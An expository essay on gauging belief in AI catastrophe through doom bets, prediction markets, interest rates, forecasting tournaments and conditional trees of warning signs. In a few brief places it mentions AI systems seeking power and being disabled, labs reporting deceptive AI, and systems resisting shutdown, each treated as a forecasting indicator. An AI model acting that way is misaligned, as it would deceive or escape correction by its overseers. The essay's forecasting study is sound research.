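Under the terms Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the world has not ended if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth, so Yudkowsky would owe the money even after a catastrophe that killed nine people in ten. If a war or a pandemic killed everyone, Caplan would technically win but could not collect, so he said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

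To find the break-even point, suppose the pessimist receives A now and must repay B after T years if the world survives. If p is the chance of doom and r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), the expected cost of repayment in today's money is (1 − p)B/(1 + r)ᵀ. The pessimist gains if this is less than A, which means that p must be above

1 − A(1 + r)ᵀ/B.

At 3% interest, $100 grows to $146.85 in 13 years, so the break-even chance is 1 − 146.85/200, or about 27%. The bet therefore shows only that Yudkowsky's credence was probably above 27% and Caplan's below it. Even that depends on the interest rate:

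| Real interest rate | Chance of doom at which the pessimist breaks even |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 43% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

Caplan called his bet with Yudkowsky primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money in 13 years without the bet. Someone who would otherwise borrow at a higher rate would gain by taking the pessimist's side even if they had no fear of AI.

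*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports Caplan's second bet, with Greg Colburn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. Because this bet has less than four years to run, its break-even chance at 3% interest is at least 44%. This equals a constant risk of about 13% a year, compared with 2.3% a year for the first bet.

Caplan adds that people who take AI doom seriously should be borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. His observation is only weak evidence that they are insincere. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 30% still sees a 70% chance of having to repay the debt, and ruin in old age could easily outweigh a few years of luxury. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% should do that before accepting Caplan's terms, because a bank loan would also go unpaid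 if the world ended.

The method cannot measure small risks. Suppose both sides agree that the chance of extinction within 13 years is 0.1%. At 3% interest, the fair repayment on $100 is $147.00, compared with $146.85 if there were no risk. Raising the interest rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point would also add 15 cents. A 1% chance that the pessimist dies penniless or refuses to pay would add $1.48, about ten times as much. The lender loses the money either way, so nobody can tell from the agreed repayment how much of the premium covers extinction and how much covers default.

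### Why long-dated markets misprice remote events

A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most traders alive, so an ordinary market could pay them. But they might have to leave their money in the market for decades. Page and Clemen (2013) showed that if a market pays no interest, traders whose beliefs are close to the current price are better off not trading.

Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 1% chance of happening and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. After T years, a "yes" contract pays $1 if the event has happened and a "no" contract pays $1 if it has not. In today's money, the "yes" contract is worth 0.01/1.04ᵀ to this trader and the "no" contract is worth 0.99/1.04ᵀ. If the two contracts together cost $1, the trader will act only at these prices:

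| Time until the market pays | Buys "yes" if it costs less than | Buys "no" if "yes" costs more than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 1.0 cents | 1.3 cents |
| 2 years | 0.9 cents | 8.5 cents |
| 10 years | 0.7 cents | 33 cents |

On the ten-year market, a few enthusiasts could hold the price at 30 cents, and a trader who was sure the true chance was 1% would have no reason to bet against them. A market on Manifold, a site that uses play money, once showed a 30% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) attributes that price to locked-up capital. The "yes" contracts could never have paid anyone, so people presumably bought them to express an opinion or to resell them.

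Fees have a similar effect. *Don't interpret prediction market prices as probabilities* gives an example with a 10% fee on profits and a 5% fee on withdrawals. Someone who pays 98 cents for a contract and wins $1 takes home 94.8 cents, so they lose 3.2 cents even though their forecast was correct. Traders can spread the withdrawal fee over many bets, but the fees still discourage them from betting against unlikely events.

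Paying interest on traders' positions would remove most of the distortion. Interactive Brokers pays half a percentage point less than the main US short-term rate. Over ten years, even that gap would keep the trader in the example from buying "no" until "yes" cost about 6 cents. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) used AI models as traders to simulate four-day and two-year markets. The longer horizon made prices less accurate, but the bias was only 0.72 percentage points, smaller than theory and earlier studies suggested. An error of that size hardly matters for a close election, but it could make a 0.1% risk of catastrophe look like 0.8%.

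The price of a bet on catastrophe is also biased low, because traders who correctly predict one can collect only if the exchange, the banks and the currency survive it.

### Interest rates as a forecast

The bond market is far larger than any prediction market, and a government bond works much like Caplan's bet. The lender pays first and gets the money back only if there is still a government to repay it and a person to spend it. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected AI to cause either extinction or explosive growth, long-term real interest rates would be high. They use a standard relation called the Ramsey rule:

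r = ρ + σg.

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how heavily people discount the future (partly because they may not live to see it), g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. People have little reason to save if they expect to become rich soon or to die soon. Lenders then become scarce, so interest rates rise.

With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% would raise the real rate from 3% to 31%. To illustrate extinction risk, Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of dying out within a year and expects their income to stay the same if it survives. At a zero interest rate, this person can borrow $10 and expect to repay $5. Borrowing stays attractive until the rate reaches 100%.

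They also put published forecasts of AI progress into a fuller model. It predicted a 30-year real rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never arrived. The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. But the predicted rate depends little on whether transformative AI would bring extinction or prosperity. Raising the chance that it would kill everyone from 0% to 100% increased the predicted rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

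The evidence that real interest rates rise with expected growth is fairly good. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow and colleagues compared real rates with growth forecasts from surveys covering 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point over five years, real rates rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points on average. Changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates, so other influences matter a great deal.

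The evidence that extinction risk affects interest rates is indirect. When a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that during the Cold War, Americans who considered nuclear war more likely saved less. These results support the idea that people save less when they expect to die early, but nobody has measured how a real change in extinction risk affects interest rates.

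### Objections to the interest-rate argument

One commenter on the original essay doubted that traders had thought about how likely transformative AI was. If nobody with enough money has thought about a risk, the price contains no information about it. Chow and colleagues reply that ignoring transformative AI would be very costly. They estimated that a three-point rise in long-term rates would reduce the value of US government bonds by at least $1 trillion, so anyone who foresaw the rise could make a fortune by betting against the bonds. They mention that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had made such a bet.

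Commenters also argued over whether investors had been slow to react to COVID-19. One recalled stocking up on supplies by 6 February 2020, two weeks before US shares began to crash. Another pointed out that 21 February was the first day that at least three countries outside China each confirmed ten or more new cases, so investors may have been waiting for firm evidence of spread. Waiting would be reasonable in a pandemic that takes months to develop, but a sudden extinction might leave no time to react.

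A disaster that arrives without warning would also give traders no time to profit, because a bet against bonds pays only if other investors become alarmed while there is still time to spend the winnings. The $1 trillion therefore gives traders little reason to correct prices for such a disaster. Chow and colleagues answer that a pessimist can borrow and spend now, and benefit whether or not the market ever reacts. But few people can borrow enough to affect a whole country's interest rate.

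Growth might not raise rates either. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) says that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth mainly brings new goods that people badly want, they may still have good reason to save for them. Chow and colleagues accept this, but note that extinction risk would raise rates even then. Growth might also fail to raise rates if its benefits go mostly to people who own shares. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a study by Maresca, who models such an economy and finds that the safe interest rate can fall almost to zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%.

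### Bond yields around AI releases

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about it should move interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by measuring US bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices, around major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The latest version of the paper covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025.

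Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To see whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After correcting for the number of bonds tested, the result was statistically significant for the 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.04) but not for 30 days (p = 0.13). Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

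This is the opposite of what the Ramsey rule predicts if faster AI progress makes extinction or explosive growth more likely. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or limitless abundance) by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would need to have started with an annual chance of at least 2.9%. That is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022.

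Andrews and Farboodi also tested whether extreme outcomes could fully explain the change in yields. Ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds would both become worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should alter their prices by the same proportion. But the ratio between the two prices changed for long-term bonds, so something else must have been affecting yields. AI news might have made wealthy investors richer and led them to save more, or it might have made US government debt look safer. The cost of insuring against a US default showed no clear change, which is some evidence against the second explanation.

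*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open models, which anyone can download and modify, bringing the total to 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was almost zero. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forward forecasts of general AI and those that pushed them back. Both studies suggest that investors react to AI news, but neither shows that investors have changed their minds about extinction.

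### What prices can bound

Suppose that extinction risk is constant and that nothing else affecting interest rates changes. If lenders want the same expected return as before, a chance P of extinction within 30 years multiplies 1 + r by (1 − P)^(−1/30). The effect on the 30-year real rate is roughly:

| Chance of extinction within 30 years | Addition to the real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.003 percentage points |
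| 1% | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 8 points |

On 31 March 2026, the US rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). If investors wanted no other reward for lending, this rate would imply a 56% chance of extinction within 30 years. They normally want some other reward, so 56% is an upper limit on their average belief, weighted by wealth, unless something else is holding rates down. This rules out a bond market dominated by people who are nearly certain of extinction, but it is little evidence of whether such people would be right.

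The same calculation cannot settle the dispute between experts and superforecasters. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. That difference would change the real rate by only about 0.07 percentage points, which is less than bond yields moved around the average AI release. Rates are also harder to interpret because companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres. Horwich (2026), in *How is AI influencing interest rates?*, reports that this pushes rates up, although weaker housing investment was offsetting the effect in August 2026.

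Halperin thinks current interest rates are strong evidence that investors do not expect 30% annual economic growth soon, but that it would be hard to tell from rates whether they expected 5%.

For a catastrophe that most people survive, even the direction of the effect on interest rates is uncertain. The risk can make people save more, which lowers rates. A low rate could therefore mean that investors feel safe, or that they are saving because they are afraid.

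## Near-term questions as tests of long-term forecasts

Questions that resolve within a few years can help people judge forecasts for 2050 or 2100 in two ways. If the forecasters who answer them accurately also agree about a distant risk, that is a reason to trust their view of it. Some near-term events would also be warning signs, so learning whether they happen should change the estimate of the risk.

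### The first 38 answers from the 2022 tournament

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had known outcomes. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the answers in September 2025, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance between the 50th percentile and the 3rd.

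Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

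AI progress was the big surprise. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what then happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
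| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the four results were independent, we could multiply their probabilities, and the evidence would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster progress than almost anyone expected plausibly contributed to all four, in which case the evidence is closer to that from a single row, between 2 and 4 to 1.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The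 difference in results therefore seems to reflect how much change each group expected more than how skilled it was.

### What a correlation near zero can show

The sample size limits how much we can infer from the lack of correlation between accuracy on these questions and views on long-term risk. With 169 people, the 95% margin around a correlation of zero is about 1.96/√166, or 0.15, and somewhat wider if dropouts are excluded, so a strong correlation is unlikely.

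Views could still be more strongly correlated with skill than with scores, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck. If r is the correlation between skill and views, and a share R of the variation in scores comes from skill, the expected correlation between scores and views is r√R. If R is 25%, for example, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15, and a sample of this size would fail to detect it about half the time.

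Recruiting more people would not fully solve the problem, because everyone's score depends on the same few years of history. If AI progress had stalled in 2023, people who expected little change would have ranked higher even though they were no better at forecasting.

The result weakens one common argument for putting the chance of extinction at 1% rather than 6%, that superforecasters have the better record, because the experts did just as well on these questions. It does not show that the two estimates are equally credible, or that good judgment is useless for long-range questions. The result is also a reason for caution about AI systems, because their parity with superforecasters comes from short-range questions too.

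The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he has not, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99/0.91). The questions about catastrophe itself will probably be even less informative. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and of extinction at 0.0001%, so they would not be surprised if neither happened.

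### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

A few forecasts have already run for much longer. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that specialists and well-educated generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of these predictions could not be fully resolved until 2022.

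Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power after at least one verifiable test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers chose slow-moving topics to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of succeeding.

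The table shows average Brier scores on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. The "base rate" columns give the scores for a rule that assigns every case the same probability, the frequency with which such events later occurred. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
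| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the generalists over all three periods. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did become declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while the generalists gave 52% and 13%. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage, and errors about borders grew about 2.5 times as fast with time as errors about proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because building a bomb depends on engineering principles that scientists understand well, whereas political scientists have no equally definite principles for predicting when a border will move.

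The proliferation result is encouraging, but it rests on few events, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea joined the declared nuclear powers during the period. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Such data cannot show whether anyone can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25. The other forecasters put it at 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists got better scores. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, and they warn that a sudden disaster will embarrass the best forecasters whenever well-informed people have been more dismissive of it than everyone else.

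Even a reliable ranking would not have helped much with the longer forecasts, because the two groups' averages are nearly the same: 29% and 30% for 50 years, 40% and 42% for 100. The specialists' estimates are more consistent with each other, though. If the risk is constant, their 11% chance over 25 years implies 1 − 0.89⁴, or 37%, over a century, close to the 40% they gave. The others' 18% implies 55%, well above their 42%. On the questions about proliferation and borders, people generally raised their estimates too little as the period lengthened. Proliferation specialists came closest to the correct formula, but expertise made no statistically significant difference overall.

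### Conditional trees

Near-term events can be informative even if nobody knows who the best forecasters are, as long as people can say in advance how each event would change their estimate. A conditional tree sets out these changes. It starts with an estimate for a distant outcome, such as extinction caused by AI, and branches according to whether an earlier event, called an indicator, happens. Each branch ends with a revised estimate.

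Let U be the distant outcome and C the indicator. The rule that a present forecast equals the weighted average of the possible later ones is then

P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not C) × P(U given not C).

Suppose the risk is 2%, and an indicator with a 10% chance of happening would raise it to 8%. If the indicator does not happen, the risk must be

(0.02 − 0.10 × 0.08) / 0.90 = 0.0133, or about 1.3%.

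There is a 10% chance that the estimate rises by 6 percentage points and a 90% chance that it falls by 0.67 points. The expected change is zero, as it should be, because anyone who expected their estimate to rise on average should raise it now. The expected size of the change, ignoring its direction, is 0.10 × 6 + 0.90 × 0.67, or 1.2 points.

The same numbers give the indicator's likelihood ratio, also called the evidence ratio. If the catastrophe is coming, the chance of seeing the indicator first is 0.10 × 0.08 / 0.02, or 40%. If it is not coming, the chance is 0.10 × 0.92 / 0.98, or 9.4%. The ratio of these chances is about 4.3. Multiplying the original odds of 2 to 98 by this ratio gives 8 to 92, the same 8% risk as before.

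The formula also limits how much an indicator can raise the probability of the catastrophe. Here P(U given C) cannot be more than 0.02/0.10, or 20%. Someone who said 30% would be giving a 3% chance to the indicator and the catastrophe both happening, which is more than their 2% for the catastrophe alone. Experienced forecasters make this mistake too.

### The value of an answer

Value of information combines an indicator's strength with its chance of happening. One version uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a change from p to q, it is

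D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

D is the improvement in expected logarithmic score that a forecaster gets by switching from p to q when q is right. The value of an indicator is the average of D over its two possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, D is 0.0528 if the indicator happens and 0.0013 if it does not, so the value is 0.10 × 0.0528 + 0.90 × 0.0013, or 0.0064.

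That number means little alone, so researchers divide it by the most that any question could be worth, which is the value of learning the outcome itself:

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For a 2% risk this is 0.098, so the indicator would remove about 6.6% of the uncertainty. Here it is beside two others, all starting from a 2% risk:

| Chance of the indicator | Risk if it happens | Risk if it does not | Expected change | Uncertainty removed |
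| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8% | 1.3% | 1.2 points | 6.6% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1.95% | 0.1 points | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.4% | 1.6% | 0.4 points | 0.4% |

An event is of little use as an indicator if it almost certainly won't happen or would barely change the risk. The two measures differ on the last two rows because the logarithmic one gives more weight to a small chance of a very large revision.

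### The 2024 study of AI indicators

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues tried the method on AI-caused extinction by 2100. In a project that ran from May 2022 to October 2023, they interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, asking which events would most change their estimates. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions.

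Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute judging each question, and about 20 minutes on each one that passed this filter. All eight were sceptics from the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where even the best cruxes would have narrowed the disagreement only slightly. Eleven experts who were worried about AI each answered a few of the same questions. On average, the superforecasters put the risk at 0.25% and the experts put it at 17%.

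For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). This is some evidence that asking experts for warning signs works better than picking popular questions, although the platforms had not been looking for signs of extinction. Even the best questions removed only a small part of the superforecasters' uncertainty:

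| Indicator | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Uncertainty removed | Experts: risk multiplied by | Uncertainty removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 13 | 3.6% | 1.9 | 1.3% |
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 23 | 6.3% | Not asked | Not asked |
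| By 2050, developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 2.4 | 1.6% | 1.4 | 3.0% |
| By 2070, no aligned general AI exists | 0.8 | 0.4% | 1.5 | 14.7% |

The last row shows that the same event can move two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. The experts would see the absence of an aligned system as a sign that the technical problem was hard. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters thought it more likely meant that nobody had built general AI at all, which would make extinction by AI less likely.

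These averages are fragile. One superforecaster gave the first indicator a 0.5% chance and said that it would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%, so learning whether it happened would remove an expected 25% of that person's uncertainty. Without this answer, the group's average would fall from 3.6% to about 0.5%. For the 2030 questions, the values implied by people's one-minute answers and by their longer answers were almost uncorrelated (0.03). Judgments about the later questions were much more stable.

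Answers to questions about 2050 to 2070 would remove an average of 5.9% of the worried experts' uncertainty, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030. This fits the trade-off that Karger and colleagues described, in which the most relevant questions take the longest to settle.

Several indicators together could matter more than any single one. Seven of the superforecasters considered every combination of four high-ranking indicators, including the first three in the table. By then their average estimate of the risk had risen to 0.94%, mostly because two of them had sharply raised their forecasts. They estimated that the risk would rise to about 10% if all four indicators happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did.

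By early December 2026, none of the 75 questions had passed its deadline. The earliest is due in 2026 and resolves positively if two of three conditions are met: AI systems working alone have published at least three review articles in good journals, AI systems working alone have written at least three apps in commercial use, or most leading researchers in mechanical engineering say in a survey that they could not do their work without AI. A few more questions are due in 2027. All 13 that reached the longer survey have deadlines in 2030 or later. McCaslin and colleagues proposed asking participants for new estimates as those questions resolve, to see whether people change their minds as much as they said they would. Until then, the results describe what forecasters expect to find persuasive, and nobody knows how accurate those expectations are.

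### Missing and ambiguous warning signs

The method is of little use if catastrophe arrives without warning, or if people cannot agree on whether a warning has occurred. Karger and colleagues concede that tracking short-range events helps only if those events come before the disaster and people can tell from them what to do about it.

In the worked example, 60% of catastrophes would come without the indicator, so its absence lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.3%. Someone who is completely reassured by a decade without the indicator has assumed that it would nearly always come before a catastrophe. The opposite mistake is to name a warning sign and then, when it doesn't appear, decide that it never mattered. Both mistakes are easier to spot if forecasters state beforehand how likely the indicator is with and without a later catastrophe.

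Ambiguity is harder to avoid. One of the study's questions is whether a costly incident or a company's own report will reveal a deceptive AI system by 2030. It resolves as "yes" if a leading laboratory publicly reports that one of its most advanced systems engaged in "deceptive" behaviour, but people could disagree about whether a staged safety test counts. For the indicator about a million deaths, a panel would have to judge whether the world's response had cut the chance of a repeat within three years by less than 10%.

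An indicator is still informative when observers sometimes misjudge whether it has happened. Suppose that they recognise the indicator in the example 80% of the time when it happens, and wrongly report it 5% of the time when it does not. The chance of a report is then 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 12.5%. If these errors are unrelated to whether the catastrophe is coming, a report raises the estimated risk to 5.6% instead of 8%, and the absence of a report lowers it to 1.5%. The expected change in the estimate falls from 1.2 percentage points to 0.9, so the forecast loses about a quarter of the information.

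Karger and colleagues recommend using clusters of indicators, each closely related to the long-range outcome but only weakly related to the others. Three signs as strong as the one in the example would raise a 2% risk to about 61% if they were independent of each other, both in worlds with the catastrophe and in worlds without it. If all three were reports of the same incident, the risk would rise to 8%, the same as with one sign.

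They also answer the broader objection that surprises make long-range forecasting pointless. They think the most useful people will probably be those who revise short-range forecasts quickly enough to guide small changes in policy, rather than those who can see decades ahead. This reply works for dangers that build up through smaller accidents, because a government that notices the early accidents can still act before later ones. It does not work for a danger that would give no sign until it was too late. Every available indicator would then be about as likely whether or not the catastrophe was coming, so all the likelihood ratios would be close to 1 and people could judge the risk only by the arguments for it.

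## Many arguments or one: breadth of evidence and persuasive force

When no warning sign can settle whether a catastrophe is coming, people have to judge the arguments that one is. A case's evidential breadth is the number of independent lines of evidence in it, and its persuasive force is how far it moves listeners' credence. A case with many independent considerations may justify more belief than a single strong argument, yet convince fewer people.

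### What each extra argument adds

A credence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Five independent arguments that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 multiply those odds by 2⁵, or 32. The new odds are 32 to 99, a credence of about 24%. Overlap between the arguments changes the result a great deal:

| Case | Combined ratio | Credence, starting from 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five independent arguments with a ratio of 2 | 32 | 24% |
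| Five overlapping arguments: 2 for the first, 1.5 for each of the others | 10.1 | 9% |
| One argument with a ratio of 10 | 10 | 9% |
| One argument with a ratio of 2, restated five times | 2 | 2% |

Arguments A and B are independent if, for someone who already knew whether the claim was true, hearing A would not change the chance of hearing B. In general, their combined ratio is

[P(A if true) / P(A if false)] × [P(B if A and true) / P(B if A and false)].

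If B only restates A, anyone who has heard A can expect to hear B whether or not the claim is true, so the second fraction is 1.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for arguments about extinction, but it helps to ask whether one mistake would undermine both arguments. An estimate of nuclear risk from past political crises and another from false alarms in warning systems could fail for different reasons, while two essays that assume AI systems will seek power would both fail if that assumption were wrong. The source of the arguments also matters, since ten writers who learned their reasons from the same book add little evidence beyond the book itself.

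Independent arguments can still do little to raise the probability of a catastrophe if they all support the same step. Suppose a catastrophe requires two unrelated steps, each with a 10% chance, so the chance of catastrophe is 1%. Five independent arguments for the first step, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the probability of that step to 78% but that of the catastrophe to only 7.8%. More arguments for the first step could never raise the total above 10%.

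### The case for many weak arguments

In *Many weak arguments vs one relatively strong argument* (2013), Jonah Sinick argues for relying on many weak arguments. Sinick, who trained as a mathematician, used to look for one fairly strong argument for or against working on AI risk, and his view kept swinging with new evidence. He noticed that some people's judgments on such questions held up better than his, and concluded that they were combining many weak, independent arguments.

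The table above shows why breadth makes a view more stable. Refuting one of the five independent arguments lowers the credence from 24% to 14%, whereas refuting the single argument with a ratio of 10 lowers it from 9% back to 1%.

Sinick's main example is the claim that studying a quantitative subject raises a student's earnings. He gives six reasons, including the high pay of people with such degrees, the demand for quantitative skills in finance and software, and the fact that a hard subject signals intelligence to employers. Each reason has a plausible rebuttal. For example, the well-paid graduates may have been more able to begin with. If each rebuttal has a 50% chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all six succeed is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Sinick allows for some overlap and is about 90% confident in the claim.

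The 1.6% is the chance that every argument fails, which is different from the chance that the claim is false, because a false claim can have sound evidence in its favour. Likelihood ratios avoid this confusion because they can be used to calculate the probability of the claim itself. Starting from even odds, three independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 2 raise that probability to 89%, and six raise it to 98%. If Sinick's six arguments are about that strong, his 90% amounts to counting them as roughly three independent ones.

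He thinks the method usually goes wrong when one hidden cause produces all the evidence. He imagines an investor who likes a start-up because its industry is growing, colleagues recommend the industry, the project looks good on its merits and impressive people are joining the field. A bubble could explain all four signs. Suppose that without a bubble each sign appears for 80% of good start-ups and 40% of bad ones, independently, so that the four together have a ratio of 16. Now add a 20% chance of a bubble that produces all four signs for good and bad start-ups alike. The ratio becomes

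(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8⁴) / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4⁴) = 2.4.

A modest chance of a common cause removes most of the value of having four signs.

Critics added that weak arguments are easy to invent, so people can collect them for whichever side they prefer. People surrounded by believers will also hear mostly arguments for belief. Suppose five independent arguments with a ratio of 2 favour a claim and five with a ratio of 1/2 oppose it. Someone who starts at 1% and hears all ten should stay at 1%, while someone who hears only the five in favour will reach 24%. Sinick's answer was to list weak arguments on both sides, ask opponents for theirs, and keep looking for strong arguments as well. That seems right, but it works only if the opponents have developed their case, and few people spend years working out why a catastrophe will not happen.

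Extra weak evidence can even count against a claim, as Chikina and Pegden (2022) prove in *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence*. They imagine a museum that displays whatever evidence villagers find when they search a forest for legendary animals. A wall of blurry Bigfoot photographs means many people have been looking, which makes the lack of a clear one more suspicious.

Suppose, for example, that half of the legendary animals are real, and that villagers pick half of the animals at random to search for. A search yields a blurry photograph for 90% of real animals and 60% of imaginary ones. Independently, it yields a clear photograph for 80% of real animals and 1% of imaginary ones. An animal with only a blurry photograph then has a 23% chance of being real, compared with 42% for an animal with no photograph.

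The paradox arises only when better evidence would be easy to get. Nobody can run a decisive test of whether AI will cause extinction, so the lack of one means little. But some steps in the argument are easy to test, such as whether present systems resist being switched off. If advocates still had only anecdotes about such a step after years of interest in the subject, listeners would have good reason to become more sceptical.

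### Why a longer case can persuade less

Listeners may average the strength of arguments instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios. Suppose someone hears one argument with a ratio of 10 and four independent ones with a ratio of 2. The product is 160, which should raise a credence of 1% to 62%. A listener who responds to the average (here the geometric mean, about 2.8) will end up at 2.7%, lower than the 9% they would have reached after hearing only the strong argument.

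Psychologists first found something like this in judgments about people. In 1981 Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley reported that irrelevant details about a person weakened the effect of information that helped predict the person's behaviour. They called this the dilution effect.

Later researchers disagreed about whether the dilution effect is an error in combining evidence. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart conclude from two experiments that the details matter because they make the person seem a better or worse example of a category. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* traces part of the effect to the everyday conversational rule that people mention things because they are relevant. A listener who follows that rule will try to use a detail that the experimenter included as padding.

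People who present a case seem not to expect their audience to average its parts. In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2011) asked some participants what they would pay for an iPod with a cover, and others what they would pay for the same package with a free song download. The first group would pay $242 on average and the second $177. Yet when 12 other people chose which package would seem more valuable to customers, 11 chose the one with the download.

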